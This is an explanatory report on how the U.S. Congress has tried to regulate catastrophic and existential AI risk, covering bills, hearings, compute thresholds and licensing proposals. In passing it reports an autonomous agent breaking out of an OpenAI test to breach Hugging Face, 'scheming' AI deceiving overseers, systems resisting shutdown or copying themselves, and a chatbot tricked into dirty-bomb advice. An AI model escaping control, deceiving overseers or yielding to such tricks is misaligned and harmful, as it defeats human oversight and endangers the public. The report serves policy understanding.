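# How the U.S. Congress has tried to regulate catastrophic and existential risk from AI

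## What Congress means by catastrophic and existential risk from AI

Since 2022, members of the U.S. Congress have drafted many bills meant to keep the most capable AI systems from killing large numbers of people or escaping human control. Some would make companies publish safety plans or submit to outside audits. Others would require a government license or let an official order a model shut down, and one would permanently ban "superintelligence", AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most domains. None of these measures had become law by December 6, 2026.

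Most bills of 2026 define catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through one of a short list of causes. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which human prospects never recover. The definition of catastrophic risk therefore covers much smaller harms, such as an accident from a listed cause that kills 51 people.

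Public debate often fails to distinguish catastrophic from existential risk. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. That phrase could describe either kind of disaster. Senator Schiff, a California Democrat, was more specific in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), writing that he had been hearing for years about "the existential threat to humankind". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that President Donald Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

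The definitions in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), use a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion and never mention extinction. A California statute, whose text appears on the legal site Counsel Stack, uses the same threshold.

A low threshold is practical because investigators can count deaths and dollars. A law that applied only to extinction would require officials to show in advance that something unprecedented was likely, and it would not cover the smaller disasters that might come first. A low threshold also covers most extinction scenarios, provided the cause is on the list, because they would exceed the required number of deaths. But the FRONTIER Act counts harm from "a single incident", so it might never apply to a gradual loss of human influence over governments and economies, even one that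 ended in permanent collapse. The proposed ban on superintelligence comes closer to addressing that risk, since its sponsors' definition includes systems capable enough to dominate humans.

### Misuse and loss of control

Harm on either scale could happen in two main ways. One is misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause destruction, such as by getting help with a chemical or biological weapon or with breaking into the computers that run a power grid. The added danger depends on how far the model's help goes beyond what the user could find elsewhere, so the FRONTIER Act counts only weapons assistance that "is not publicly available". A developer can train the model to refuse such requests and can screen its customers. The developer also has to guard the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds, because a thief who copied them could retrain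 the model to stop refusing.

The other route is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user and they cannot reliably stop it. This can happen without anyone intending harm. The worry has become more concrete with the spread of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside one of OpenAI's own tests, with an unreleased model. A break-in at one company is far from extinction, but it showed members of Congress an AI system doing damage outside the company that was testing it.

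Misuse and loss of control can start at different stages, which matters for the design of a law. Much misuse starts when outsiders gain access to a model, so a check before public release can catch a good deal of it. Loss of control can start earlier, during training or while the developer uses the model inside the company, before or without release. A statute limited to products on the market would not cover those cases. It might also not cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for that process.

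Some sponsors define the risk more broadly. S. 2938, from Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut), lists loss of control, weaponization by foreign adversaries, "scheming behavior" (roughly, an AI system deceiving the people in charge of it), and serious erosions of civil liberties and economic competition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A regulator using that list would have a far broader job than one charged with preventing mass casualties.

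### Frontier models and the count of operations

Most of these bills apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the term "a moving relative benchmark", because today's frontier models will soon be ordinary. It names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders, and says Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also building frontier models.

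A moving benchmark makes a poor legal test, since a company needs to know whether a law applies before it spends the money. Legislators have therefore mostly turned to a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the law applies. The usual threshold is a total of 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication, and training repeats such steps to adjust the model's weights until its outputs improve. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would take a little over three years to reach the threshold, and a data center a hundred times as fast would take just under twelve days. The FRONTIER Act adds later rounds of training to the original run, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

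Computation serves as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and because a developer can estimate the total before training begins. Testing each model for those abilities would be more direct, but the tests are not ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, says there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, recursive self-improvement, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That gap probably explains much of the appeal of measuring computation instead. A high threshold also exempts most of the industry. Biometric Update describes the one in S. 2938 as deliberately high, so that it covers frontier-class models but not routine commercial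 AI.

A fixed computation threshold becomes less accurate at identifying dangerous models over time. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with less computation, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware lets developers use more computation on ordinary models, so more of these exceed it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, which addresses only the second problem. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

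The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, sets its thresholds in dollars instead. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would cover a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers it to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Revenue is easy to audit but a poor guide to danger, because a new model can be fully capable of harm before it has earned anything.

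Setting any such line risks either over-regulation, which imposes rules whose costs exceed the harm they prevent, or under-regulation, which leaves in place a danger that a worthwhile rule would have reduced. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported an example of each from a December panel. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, pointed to online safety requirements that make services verify their users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He argued that small businesses bear the heaviest costs of inconsistent rules and that some may withdraw from a state, leaving residents without the service. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, worried about under-regulation. He objected to a proposed three-year federal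 bar on state AI rules, calling three years "a lifetime in AI", because new risks could appear while states were barred from responding.

### How a bill becomes law, and when it overrides the states

A proposal often begins as a discussion draft, which has no formal standing. Once a member introduces it as a bill, the leadership refers it to one or more committees, which may hold hearings, amend it and vote to send it on. Most bills never leave committee. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23, 2026, the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. A bill that leaves committee needs a simple majority in the House. In the Senate a majority is usually not enough, because opponents can prolong debate until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress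 can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If a bill is still unfinished when the two-year Congress ends, it expires, and a member must reintroduce it in the next Congress for it to be considered again.

Congress does pass bipartisan bills. On November 9, 2026, senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permitting and data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trump signed it on December 3 (Neenan, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, 2026). The law requires new data centers to plan for the cost of the electricity they use, but does not address the safety of the AI models inside them.

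Sponsors who cannot get a separate vote look for a "vehicle", a bill that Congress feels it must pass, and try to attach their own text to it. They favor the annual defense authorization, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs agreed to attach three bills restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Such measures can still be removed before the bill passes. A year earlier, the chipmaker Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that got a similar measure stripped from the defense authorization.

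Much of the bargaining over AI bills concerns preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Federal law already prevails where the two directly conflict, but Congress may go further and bar states from regulating a whole subject. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would do this in part by prohibiting states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. In November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes as overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in place. A floor may change little for a company that wants one rulebook. To support the industry's case for a single rulebook, the trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131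 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### The position on December 6, 2026

No federal statute regulates frontier models for catastrophic risk. *Regulating AI* (Harris, 2025), a Congressional Research Service report, found that lawmakers had neither granted broad authority to regulate the development or use of AI nor prohibited it. Congress had mostly passed narrower provisions. Eighteen months later, the Associated Press reported that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could be included in a final law.

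*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) compares three serious proposals: a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

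For now, the companies' formal commitments rest on a voluntary accord that the heads of the largest AI companies signed with Trump in September. Six of the companies agreed at a December 3 meeting to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also set a target of January 31, 2027, for independent board committees to review their compliance.

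The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any AI bill that has not passed by then will expire. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but with fewer than 60 Senate seats, and Trump will still be able to veto bills.

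## How extinction risk entered Congress, 2022 to 2024

In December 2022 Congress passed a law that defines existential risk but does not name AI in its list of threats. In 2023 the heads of two leading AI companies told senators that AI could go badly wrong, and by July at least one senator was speaking of human extinction. Congress still passed no safety rules for the companies building AI.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

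Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the act as a separate Senate bill in June 2022. LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) shows that the bill reached the Senate calendar on December 13 and went no further. Ten days later, a version of it became law as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023. The original bill would have set up an interagency committee, but the final law gave the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

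The U.S. Code now defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of an event serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Both definitions set a far higher threshold than most 2026 bills do. The statute's examples are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and threats from "emerging technologies", a category that would include AI.

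The act required a report to Congress within a year and another every ten years after that. Each report must include experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall in the next ten years. It must also list possible threats, even very unlikely ones. It may recommend legislation, but only to support further assessment. The act also required officials to plan for feeding and protecting civilians after a catastrophe, but it gave them no authority over anyone developing a dangerous technology.

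RAND, a nonprofit research organization, carried out the assessment. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) explicitly included AI, which the statute had left implicit, as one of six hazards. Their chapter on AI covers how it could contribute to nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage and the breakdown of governments, economies and critical infrastructure. It also covers "global human disempowerment", which is close to the gradual loss of influence that the FRONTIER Act's single-incident rule might not cover.

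RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, sent on October 31, 2024, reported that overall catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably rise further in the coming decade. RAND did not expect the risk from supervolcanoes or from asteroids and comets to grow, so the increase had to come from one or more of the other four hazards, which included AI. The newsletter went out ten months after the first report to Congress was due, and after senators had held their main hearings on the subject.

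### Altman asks for a license

OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks before the act became law, and the chatbot got senators' attention much more directly. On May 16, 2023, the Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held a hearing that Hawley, its senior Republican, said could not have happened a year earlier. Blumenthal, the chair, opened it by playing an AI imitation of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written.

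*Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, shows Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking senators to regulate his industry. When John Kennedy (R-Louisiana) demanded two or three specific reforms in plain English, Altman proposed three. A new agency would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. Before release, each model would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and escaping its developer's computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would check that the model met the standards.

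Jon Ossoff (D-Georgia) asked which systems such a law would cover. Altman said the easiest threshold to set was an amount of computation, though it would have to change, and to come down as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's behavior or beliefs, or helping to create new biological agents. Most later bills used a computation threshold, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced left out his caveat about lowering it.

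Supporters of licensing often cited other industries. Lindsey Graham (R-South Carolina) pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from a federal commission. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, preferred the Food and Drug Administration's model, under which developers would have to show outside scientists that a system's benefits outweigh its harms. Cory Booker (D-New Jersey) mentioned the several agencies that regulate cars.

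Social media came up repeatedly as the mistake to avoid. Dick Durbin (D-Illinois) recalled that Congress had given online platforms room to develop through Section 230, which shields them from many lawsuits over what their users post. He was unhappy with the result, citing child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales.

Extinction hardly came up in the discussion. Blumenthal quoted an old statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, "which is really my biggest nightmare". Altman answered the question about jobs. Marcus pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not yet said what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but did not say how.

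Kennedy more bluntly asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone. When Hawley summed up the dangers near the end of the hearing, he listed lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of behavior and opinion, and damage to elections, but not extinction. He asked whether he had missed anything, then moved on to his next question before anyone could reply.

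### The case against licensing

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, thought Congress should regulate particular uses of AI, not the underlying technology. The riskiest uses would get the strictest rules, and existing agencies could enforce them. Under pressure from Graham, she conceded that some tools might need a license, but she did not agree that the country needed a new agency. Mazie Hirono (D-Hawaii) objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so it would be hard to separate the two in a law organized by use. Such a law would also do little about loss of control, where the harm comes from behavior no user asked for.

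Peter Welch (D-Vermont), who favored an agency, asked what could go wrong with one. Altman worried that it might slow American companies while China advanced, or impose burdens too heavy for startups, though not for OpenAI. Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its regulator. He said the government would appear to be acting, but the rules would mainly "keep out the little players". This was awkward for Altman, who was asking for licenses while running one of the market's leading companies.

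Altman responded by proposing stricter rules for OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and lighter ones for startups, open-source developers and independent researchers. This would protect firms that stayed small, but a newcomer would still need a license once it became a serious competitor to OpenAI. Altman also told Booker that few companies could afford to train the most advanced models, and that a small number would be easier to monitor. If he was right, the cost of computing would keep out most newcomers before licensing did, which weakens the objection to licensing but also suggests that the market was already concentrated.

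Hawley distrusted agencies altogether because, he said, they usually end up controlled by the companies they regulate. He would rather "just let people sue you". Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but he thought they were too slow, and in some ways slower than Congress, because a case can take a decade or more. Hawley argued more persuasively that the threat of a large judgment can change a company's behavior long before any verdict. But that threat is weakest for the worst outcomes, because a company could not pay for a global catastrophe and nobody would be left to sue after extinction.

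Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, favored an agency but doubted that creating one would be enough. He told the witnesses that with an agency without money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them."

None of the witnesses pressed for a halt to AI development. Earlier that year, thousands of people, including Marcus, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. Marcus now said he had signed to draw attention to the problem, and that companies should hold off on releasing systems to huge numbers of people without outside review. Altman preferred safety standards to a pause of fixed length. Booker thought a pause was impossible because no one could enforce it, and Blumenthal warned that foreign adversaries would keep developing AI.

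### Extinction gets a hearing

Ten weeks later, Blumenthal raised extinction as a risk in itself, no longer as a way of talking about jobs. He opened the July 25 hearing with the risk of "potentially even human extinction", according to the transcript, also titled *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). He wanted an agency that would do research as well as make rules, so that the country would have defenses against a system built to resist being turned off. He welcomed the voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies that the White House had announced four days earlier, but called them unspecific and unenforceable.

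Amodei concentrated on biological weapons. He said Anthropic had spent six months studying the danger with biosecurity experts. According to him, some steps in making such a weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and the AI of 2023 could supply part of it, though unreliably. If the trend continued, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years. His evidence was Anthropic's own research and an extrapolation from it, but he gave senators a specific mechanism and timeframe.

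He asked Congress to require safety tests before release, including some run by outsiders and government security experts. He also admitted that the science of testing was at an early stage, and that without better measurement a regulator would be "a rubber stamp". In 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology found that better measurement was still lacking.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work helped create modern AI, was more worried about losing control of systems smarter than people. He thought human-level AI might be a few years or a few decades away. He recommended licenses with standard duties to evaluate and reduce harm, independent audits, and restrictions on systems with unacceptable risks. He estimated that the right regulation could reduce the chance of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". He did not explain the calculation, so the figure is best read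 as a sign of his confidence in regulation. Because some people would ignore any rule, he also wanted nonprofit laboratories in several allied countries to develop defenses. He wanted the work spread across countries in case one of their governments became undemocratic while it controlled a superhuman AI.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed two more ways to enforce safety. One was a kill switch that operators would have to use if a system copied itself or broke into other computers, as the OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face did in 2026. The other was a compulsory recall, which would take a system that broke the rules off the market until its developer could show that it would not break them again.

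Russell argued that the risk of losing a product to a recall would give a company reason to spend its own money on understanding how the product worked. By his figures, investors were putting about $10 billion a month into startups pursuing human-level AI, some ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, so no agency could match the companies' resources. Amodei agreed that Congress should provide for recalls, because some models would pass tests and later prove unsafe.

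A developer cannot recall a model whose weights anyone can download, because it has no control over the copies. Bengio said governments should stop companies from releasing more large models this way. He repeated fellow researcher Geoffrey Hinton's question: if nuclear bombs were software, would anyone allow them to be open source? Amodei thought the open models released so far posed limited risks, but was very concerned about where the trend was heading.

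Russell drew a more encouraging lesson from nuclear power. He said regulators had once accepted reactor designs with one expected major core accident every 10,000 years, and the standard was now one every 10 million years. Engineers could meet it because they understood their materials and designs, but nobody yet understood AI systems that well.

*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the amount of attention to existential risk surprising. The senators still spent much of their time on other topics. Blumenthal's first question was about the 2024 election. Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) asked about telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn (R-Tennessee) about privacy and musicians' livelihoods. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, the supply of chips from Taiwan and the low pay of Kenyan workers who had screened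 violent material for OpenAI. His "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI. All three witnesses considered the extreme risks serious, so nobody on the panel argued the opposing view.

### A framework, a forum and two reports

Blumenthal had moved closer to Hawley's position on lawsuits. At the July hearing he agreed that agencies often become captives of industry, and called a private right to sue "one very good check" on that. In September 2023 the two senators announced a framework for a bill that would have an independent oversight body license AI companies, make the companies legally liable for harm, and require them to be more open about their systems. The objections raised to licensing in May applied to this framework too.

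Unlike in July, participants disagreed at a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" that December. Some urged Congress to act, while others considered the risk speculative. A Senate policy roadmap followed in May 2024 and a House task force report in December, but neither had the force of law. Also in 2024, Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King took up the idea of licensing for the most powerful models. Hawley and Blumenthal later turned to mandatory government testing. The Department of Homeland Security's next report to Congress on existential risk is due in 2033.

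## The Romney, Reed, Moran and King plan to license the most powerful models

On April 16, 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Angus King (I-Maine) proposed requiring developers to get a federal license before releasing the most powerful AI models. They made the proposal in a letter to the colleagues who were preparing the Senate's AI roadmap. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed licenses in 2023 as part of a broader framework, but the new plan dealt only with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. Its sponsors dropped the license requirement when they turned the plan into a bill eight months later.

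The Office of Senator Reed (2024) published the letter and the framework together. A model would need a license if its training took more than 10^26 operations and it was either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators took the 10^26 threshold from an executive order that President Biden had signed the previous October. The announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, describes such models as "still yet to be developed".

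Oversight would start with companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power, which would have to report big purchases and check who their customers are, especially foreign ones. Developers would have to notify the overseer before training a model, build in safeguards against the four threats, and protect the model from theft. Before releasing it, they would have to undergo an evaluation and obtain the license.

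The license would come in tiers. A developer could publish a low-risk model's weights for anyone to download, but could offer a riskier model only to vetted customers or for limited public use. This made technical sense because a model might be safe enough behind its developer's filters but too dangerous as a download. In comments to the senators on the framework, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, advised treating any model with public weights as if it had no safety training.

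IBM opposed licensing and favored open models. In Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), Chris Padilla, an IBM vice president, argued that a large community of developers could find dangers better than one company checking its own product. Instead of licensing, he wanted the courts to hold developers and users liable for harm. Outside scrutiny probably finds more flaws, but once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can make them install a fix.

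### Who would issue the licenses

The senators offered four candidates. One was a committee of several agencies, modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. It would draw on people who already worked on germs, chemicals, computer security and nuclear materials. But no single agency would be responsible for the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how that can go wrong. When the Trump administration blocked two Anthropic models in 2026, the Commerce Department formally made the decision, but White House officials, the Treasury secretary and business leaders had fought over it. The government's AI testing center apparently had little influence, though it seems to have tested one of them days earlier. A statute could give a committee a chair and a deadline,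 which that improvised process lacked.

The second candidate was the Commerce Department, which houses the government's standards institute, NIST, and the bureau that enforces export controls. Nicholas Reese, a professor at New York University, objected in PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say* that Commerce and NIST "are not set up as 'oversight' agencies" and would need new powers from Congress. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that no agency has the authority to license models, so any other candidate would need new powers too.

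Commerce's mission is a more serious problem, because a department that exists to promote economic growth may be reluctant to hold back a profitable product. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict. According to the NRC's *History*, a 1954 law required it both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, critics said that the commission promoted the industry at the expense of safety, and in 1974 the government abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate bodies.

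The Energy Department, the third candidate, had supercomputers, national laboratories and long experience handling nuclear secrets. But it had inherited the promotional half of the old commission's work, so choosing it might not avoid the conflict. Future of Life Institute's *US Federal Agencies* also describes the department's science office, which coordinates AI work across the laboratories, as "non-regulatory".

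The remaining option was a new agency. The senators argued that frontier models pose novel risks that do not fit neatly within any existing agency's job, and the nuclear precedent also favors a separate regulator. Reese called a new agency "an extreme step" that would add a layer of approval for the military and the intelligence agencies. He preferred an existing Homeland Security office that counters weapons of mass destruction.

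### From a license to a possible veto

On December 19, 2024, the senators and Maggie Hassan (D-New Hampshire) introduced S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). They chose the Commerce Department to house a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, which a Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience would have led. The bill kept part of the committee idea, since eight agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more.

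The definition of a covered model kept the framework's two conditions almost unchanged and added a third, that users in the United States could access the model. The list of threats grew to five with the addition of radiological weapons, such as a "dirty bomb" that scatters radioactive material.

The bill made the rules for hardware more specific. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing companies would have to follow "know-your-customer" standards when dealing with foreigners. They would record each customer's name, internet address, real owners and place of use, and report customers who might threaten national security. Owners of data centers capable of 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach the training threshold in under 12 days, would have to report their locations. The bill dropped the requirement to notify the government before training, so officials would not necessarily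 know what developers were training in those data centers.

The biggest change was to the rules for releasing a model. The office would design an evaluation, and the developer would run it and submit the results with a notice that it wanted to deploy the model. The under secretary could then open a review, which would use a standard rubric to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. The review would have to finish within 90 days after the office accepted the notice. If the under secretary found that the model still posed one of the five risks to national security, the office could prohibit its deployment.

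The bill would let a developer release its model if it heard nothing from the government, which the framework would not have allowed. The sponsors' summary, Office of Senator Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, promises a "presumption of approval". The bill doesn't use that phrase, but its procedure comes close, because the government would have to act to stop a release. The bill also dropped the framework's tiers, so an official who thought a model safe for vetted customers but not for public download could only prohibit the release or allow it, although the developer could submit a more cautious plan afterward.

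The 90-day review period also left a loophole. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reports that developers would have to give the office that long to review a model, but the bill's text only sets a deadline for the office and does not expressly forbid a developer to release the model in the meantime. The Secretary of Commerce could have closed this gap by regulation. Otherwise, a developer could publish a model's weights on the first day, and a prohibition on the ninetieth would come too late. Russell and Amodei had recommended in 2023 that regulators be able to recall a model that passed review and later proved dangerous, but the bill did not expressly give the office that power.

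If the office prohibited a model, the developer would get an explanation and could ask for a second review, which the office would have to finish in 90 days. The developer could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee who could overrule the office and would have another 90 days to decide. A developer that lost the first review and then used both remedies in turn might wait about nine months for a final answer.

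*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) notes that the framework named no consequences for breaking its rules. The bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024), added severe penalties. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and failing to comply with any other part of the act could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day.

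### What the model adds

The evaluation would compare a model's danger with what the bill called "baseline risk", a measure of a person's ability to create one of the five threats without access to a covered model.

In a hypothetical lock-picking test, an examiner gives 100 untrained people a locked door, an afternoon and the internet. Ten of them open the door, so the baseline is 10 percent. Another 100 people get the same conditions plus the model. If 12 succeed, the success rate is two percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be luck. If 60 succeed, it is 50 points higher, and the examiner should worry even if every fact the model supplied was already in a library book.

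The senators had that last case in mind. Their letter conceded that a dedicated person could find much of the dangerous information online, but argued that the risk grew when one tool gathered it for people without expertise. They cited Matt Korda, a researcher who had tricked a chatbot into explaining how to build a dirty bomb. Its first answers contained widely available information, but further questions produced more precise advice. A test of what people can do would cover that kind of help, but the FRONTIER Act's exception for publicly available information might exclude it.

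The result would depend heavily on who took the test. Professional locksmiths might open 98 doors without the model and 99 with it, so a model that greatly helped beginners would look harmless. The bill referred only to "a person" and left the under secretary to decide who should be tested. It also set no limit on how large an increase was acceptable.

The baseline could also rise over time. It excluded covered models, so a developer could not excuse its own model by pointing to an equally dangerous rival above the threshold. But the people in the first group could still use smaller AI models. Suppose these improved until 50 of the 100 beginners could open the door with one. A frontier model that raised the number to 60 would then add only ten points, even though as many beginners could open the door as when it added 50.

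Testers cannot ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so they must rely on substitutes such as written questions or harmless laboratory tasks. MIRI warned that researchers also lacked a reliable way to draw out everything a model can do. A low score may mean the model is safe or the tester did not try hard enough, and a developer testing its own product has little reason to try harder. MIRI wanted outside audits because companies should not be "grading their own homework". The sponsors' summary calls the evaluation a "take-home test". The government would design the test and could grade the results, but the developer would run it unsupervised. The office could demand additional materials, which might have included access to the model.

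The bill authorized $50 million for the office, which Congress would still have had to appropriate. Running its own tests would have strained that budget. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* later estimated that a strong federal testing center would need $155 million to $275 million to set up and then $67 million to $155 million a year, though that center would have had its own secure computers and a wider mission. For an office that would mostly have reviewed other people's tests, $50 million was a reasonable start, and it was five times what the existing center in the Commerce Department was getting in mid-2025.

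### The limits, and what they left out

The bill had several protections against over-regulation. The under secretary could not require developers to test for anything except the five listed risks, whether through the evaluation or through the standards for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A future administration could not have used either to regulate a chatbot's politics or its effect on jobs.

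The sponsors also stated, in a nonbinding "sense of Congress" clause, that new requirements should "not bar new entrants". The compute threshold protected small companies more, because few could afford to cross it. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) promised "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation". The cost would have been close to nothing for most of the industry, but a nine-month dispute over a new model could have been very expensive for the few companies above the threshold.

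The threshold would also have covered less over time. MIRI cited research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computation, without being subject to the office's rules. MIRI had asked for a regulator with the power to change the threshold. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would recommend changes to Congress at least every two years, and Congress would have to pass them.

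Loss of control was not among the five risks, although MIRI had urged the senators in May 2024 to cover it. MIRI wanted developers to test, starting during training, whether a model would attack other computers to gain resources, copy itself to computers outside the company or manipulate the people running it.

The bill did not follow this advice. Its evaluation compared what a person could do with and without a model, so it did not measure what the model might do unprompted. It applied only to developers seeking to "deploy" a model, which the bill defined as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. The bill would therefore have required no evaluation or notice for OpenAI's test of the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. The cyber part of the evaluation might still have exposed a model's skill at breaking into computers before a public release, and that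 skill is dangerous whether a person directs the model or it acts unprompted.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation nevertheless said the bill would guard against the "misuse and misalignment" of frontier models (MacKenzie, *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*). The group was right about misuse but mostly wrong about misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The bill does not use the word. The closest it comes is its definition of red-teaming, which includes looking for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", but only those related to the five risks. The office would also have studied unforeseen dangers every two years, with no power to act on what it found.

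There was a case for leaving out loss of control, since an official without a sound test for it might block models arbitrarily or approve them all. MIRI replied that the difficulty called for more research. The sponsors could have let the office add such tests once they worked, but the bill would have required another act of Congress to add them.

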